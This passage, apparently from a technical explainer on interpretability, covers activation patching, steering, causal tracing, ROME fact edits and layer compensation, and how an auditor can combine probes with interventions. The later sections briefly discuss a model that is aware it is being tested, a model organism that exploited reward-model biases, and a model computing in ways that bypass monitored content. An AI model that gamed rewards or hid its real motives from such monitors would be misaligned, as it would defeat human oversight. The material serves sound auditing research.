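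Part of the curve follows from the architecture. If the researcher replaced the activations at all tokens at once, the output would match the Oakland run at every layer, because those activations determine everything above them. She therefore usually patches one token at a time. At the city's token, a patch at the bottom of the model has its full effect on the next word, because it amounts to changing the city. A patch at the top has no effect, because no layer remains to pass the content on. At the last token, a patch has no effect at the bottom, because both prompts have the same word there, and its full effect at the top. The sweep is informative because it shows the depth at which the effect fades at the city's token and appears at the last token.

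In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, so she doesn't need a second run to copy from. When she steers at each layer in turn, she should scale the vector to the length of that layer's activations. Lawson and colleagues found that activations get longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length would have less influence in later layers.

A small change to the two-bit example shows how far a probe sweep and a patching sweep can differ. Suppose the model writes a XOR b at layer 20 but doesn't cancel the two bits:

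h_20 = a·v_a + b·v_b + (a XOR b)·v_x

If the later layers use only v_x, the results for a would be:

| Measurement | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for a | 100% | 100% |
| Answers that change when a researcher flips a | 100% | 0% |

At layer 20, the bit is still readable, but the model no longer uses it. A tool that reported the bit there would describe the activation correctly. However, the bit affected the answer only through what the model had computed from it in earlier layers.

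### Editing a planned rhyme

The experiment that steered Claude Opus 4.6 from a rabbit rhyme towards a mouse shows a similar mismatch in a real model. The NLA's text for the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" already mentions a rabbit, so the plan is readable there at about two-thirds depth. Besides replacing the rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They then steered with the difference Δ between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original texts, at the line break only:

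h → h + α · ||h|| · Δ / ||Δ||

At strengths α of 0.5 and above, no completion ended in "rabbit", but fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house", because some lines partly broke down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half.

They also tried direct patching, replacing the activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited text and rescaled to the original activation's length. This did not change the rhyme on Opus. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same kind of patch consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

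Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give three possible reasons for the weak results on Opus. The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly.

The success on Haiku 3.5 favours the explanation based on layers. That explanation also has a plausible mechanism, because a patch at two-thirds depth leaves the line break's activations in the lower layers unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to them. But the comparison changed both the model and the layer. Patching Haiku 3.5 at two-thirds depth, or Opus at several depths, would separate their effects.

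The other explanations are hard to rule out. The first line stays in the prompt, so Opus could work out the rabbit rhyme again from "grab it" after the patch. In Haiku 3.5, changing the planned rhyme worked only at the line break, but Opus may store its plan differently.

The reconstructor could also be the problem, because patching uses the difference between the two texts at its original size, while steering enlarges it. Steering with an α of 0.5 turns the activation by about 27 degrees if the steering vector is at right angles to it. Denamganaï found that changing one token in a description turned the Qwen NLA's reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees. The rabbit edit changed many more words, but it could still have moved the reconstruction too little to affect the rhyme.

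Changing some of what Opus represents at two-thirds depth can still change its answers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, they steered at one token, the closing bracket of the tag that described the reward. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. But small changes to the prompt affected whether Opus gave even numbers at all, and the researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

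### Tracing facts and editing them

Researchers had already tested whether the layer that matters in a patching experiment is the best one to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching in which one of the two prompts is a damaged copy of the other.

In one example, a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one token and layer of the noised run. The tracing effect is the probability that returns:

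effect = p(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − p(Seattle | noise)

Researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once, such as five or ten, so the method can't assign a fact to a single layer.

The largest average effects were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then tested this with ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer. The edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best in the middle layers, peaking at the 18th. The researchers took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

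Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match held for individual facts as well as on average. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, could complete correctly. They then used ROME at various layers to replace each answer with a false one, and scored the edit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

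At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%, even though many facts were traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

| Used to predict the edit score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

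The case is weaker than the table suggests. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for the tracing effect to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship appeared when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt, which is the task most like tracing.

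They suggest this is because an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that successfully editing a fact at a layer doesn't confirm that it is stored there, because tracing shows where a run carries the information, while editing shows where a change is effective.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions both halves of the original argument, reporting that many facts don't show the claimed tracing pattern and that ROME scored much lower on tests of symmetry and synonymy. An edited model might name Rome as the capital of Canada in the wording used for the edit but not in other wordings. The edit may therefore have changed a link between particular tokens more than the model's knowledge.

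The results on facts come from permanent changes to weights, whereas an auditor would usually change activations in a single run. The rhyme experiment is closer to what she would do, and the choice of layer may have mattered a good deal there. The results on facts still give her a reason not to assume that the model normally stores the content in the layer where steering works best.

### Why a failed intervention doesn't clear a layer

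If removing content from a layer leaves the output unchanged, later layers may have compensated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind as it completed facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. To measure the importance of each layer's parts, they passed each part's output directly through the model's output head to see how much it raised the answer's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. They also replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

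Replacing a part's output should lower the answer's logit by at least as much as the part directly contributes, since the replacement can also disrupt the layers above. For most prompts and layers the drop was smaller, and outside the late layers it correlated poorly with the direct contribution. When the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 18, the attention output at layer 20 contributed more. Some later components that normally lower the logit also lowered it less.

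With invented numbers, suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the logit. After its removal, layer 20's contribution rises from 1 to 3, and a later component's changes from −2 to −1. The total change is

−4 + (3 − 1) + (−1 + 2) = −1

An intervention sweep would give layer 18 an importance of 1, although the layer normally contributes 4. Other layers usually compensated only partly, so removing an important layer still tended to lower the logit. But an auditor looking for a weak effect could easily miss it.

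Another kind of compensation happens in the next layer, even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. When they doubled one layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the addition, the next layer often added some of the same content back, especially early in the model.

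The correction depends on direction. For a small change Δ along certain directions, the next layer responds with roughly λΔ, which leaves

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers examined the fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's addition, which together explained a little over 15% of its variance. For these directions, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. At −1 the next layer cancels a change along the direction completely, and at 0.5 it enlarges the change by half. Two steering vectors of equal length at the same layer could therefore have very different effects, regardless of what the model normally does with the content they represent.

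Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may help explain why earlier researchers had to amplify SAE features to as much as ten times their highest observed value. The correction they measured began to weaken once they more than doubled a layer's addition. However, they scaled the layer's existing output rather than adding new vectors, so the link to steering is a hypothesis. In Llama 3.1 8B, they also found more corrections on line breaks than on ordinary words, an average of 12.4 per token compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". If Opus is similar, the line break may be an unusually hard place to steer a rhyme.

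Copies of the same content can hide an effect even when the model does not compensate for the change. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two tokens marks it as a test. Removing the mark from one token changes nothing, because the other is enough, but removing both ends the refusal. A sweep that changes one token at a time would show no effect at any layer, although the mark causes every refusal. The auditor can avoid this by changing groups of tokens and layers together, but will learn less about where the content is.

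### Why a successful intervention doesn't prove ordinary use

A strong intervention may work by creating an activation that no ordinary text produces. Patrawala and colleagues warn of this for the extremes of their experiment, where they removed or doubled everything a layer adds. Suppose the later layers would produce a refusal whenever the activation had a large component along some vector v, but this component is always near zero in ordinary text. Steering along v would then make the model refuse, even though v plays no part in its usual refusals.

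Patching uses activations from real text, so each one is a value the model can produce, but the combination may still be unusual. In the Dallas example, the patched run has a vector for Oakland in the middle of a sentence, while the lower layers and the sentence's other activations still represent Dallas.

Controls can reduce the doubt. The reward experiment passed one control, since a random vector had less effect than the edit. The attempt to correct Gemma's maths mistakes failed a stricter one, because edits taken from other problems worked about as often as a problem's own edit. The auditor should also look for the weakest intervention that has an effect, since a small change is less likely to take the model outside its normal range.

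Adding a vector for "this is a test" may show that the signal can cause refusals. It also helps to remove the signal from runs where the model already refuses. If the signal causes those refusals, some of them should disappear. In the model organism that exploited reward-model biases, suppressing the relevant features reduced the model's odd behaviours. This is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses those features than producing the behaviours in an unmodified model would have been.

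### Readable but inert content

Dingeto found content that was easy to read but had almost no effect on behaviour. After Pythia-160M was trained to keep chosen words decodable, a fresh probe detected 64 such words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. But Dingeto lists as a limitation of the method that patching the layer that held the designated content barely changed behaviour, by about 0.003. The paper doesn't give the unit or describe the patching procedure, so it is hard to conclude more from this figure than that the effect was small.

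The training objective makes this result unsurprising. It adds two losses:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w · (loss of the linear predictors)

The model can lower the second loss by encoding the words in a direction that no later layer uses, and nothing in the objective penalizes that. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared. A newly trained probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 words had occurred eight tokens earlier fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps, and to 17% after 2,000. Ordinary language modelling apparently did little to keep the words in that form.

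This case is artificial, and content that a model learns to represent without such pressure may be inert less often. But Patrawala and colleagues suggest one way inert content could arise naturally. A layer may write features for several interpretations of a token, and the next layer may use the context to remove the wrong ones. At "202" in 1,808,202, for example, the first layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", some of which the next layer removes. A tool that read the activation between those two layers could report an interpretation that the next layer removes. This account fits their measurements, but they did not test it directly.

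Content that is readable but doesn't affect the model's behaviour could falsely alarm or falsely reassure an auditor. A probe might detect the model's suspicion that it is being tested, even though that suspicion never influences the answer. Dingeto also warns that a model could compute something in a way that bypasses the monitored content, so a harmless-looking motive that the auditor can read might not be the one that drives the model's behaviour.

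### Combining a probe sweep with an intervention sweep

The two sweeps are easiest to compare when they test the same direction. Replacing a whole activation changes everything it represents, so the output might change for a reason unrelated to the probe. If w is the probe's weight vector, a researcher can instead copy only the part that the probe reads from run B into run A:

h′ = h_A + [(w·h_B − w·h_A) / ||w||²] · w

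The probe then gives h′ the same score as h_B, while everything at right angles to w stays as it was in run A. If the output doesn't change, the model may be using a different direction that correlates with w, so she should also patch the whole activation.

| Probe at a layer | Intervention there | What the results support | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Changes the output | The output depends on the content, or a close correlate, at that layer | Other layers matter as much, or the change created an unusual state |
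| Works | Has no effect | The content is readable, but changing it there isn't enough | It is a leftover, another copy exists, or later layers compensate |
| Fails | Changes the output | Activity at that layer can influence the behaviour | The content has a form the probe misses, or the intervention overrode the usual process |
| Fails | Has no effect | The layer is a low priority | Either test was too weak |

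Agreement between probe and intervention results is much stronger evidence when it holds across neighbouring layers than when it appears at only one. Suppose a probe for test awareness becomes accurate at layer 20, and copying activations along the probe's direction from one run to another starts to change refusals at the same layer. If both effects persist to layer 35, and copying along random directions has no effect, the auditor has good grounds for reading one of those layers. Intervening at each layer can also help the auditor choose where to read when probes work about equally well across layers, as they did when predicting preferences from layers 26 to 35 of Gemma-3-27B.

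If probes can still read the content at layers where intervening no longer changes the answer, the model has probably already passed the content to later tokens. The auditor can check this by intervening at those tokens. A tool that reads the higher layers could still help her detect the content, but she would need the lower layers to study how it affects the answer.

The measurements by McGrath and colleagues suggest that readouts and interventions will often disagree. Their output-head measure is a kind of readout of what each layer adds, not of the whole stream, and in most layers it disagreed with the effect of replacing the layer's output. They traced the disagreement mainly to compensation in later layers. When a probe works but an intervention fails, an auditor should therefore measure how the later layers respond before concluding that the content is inert.
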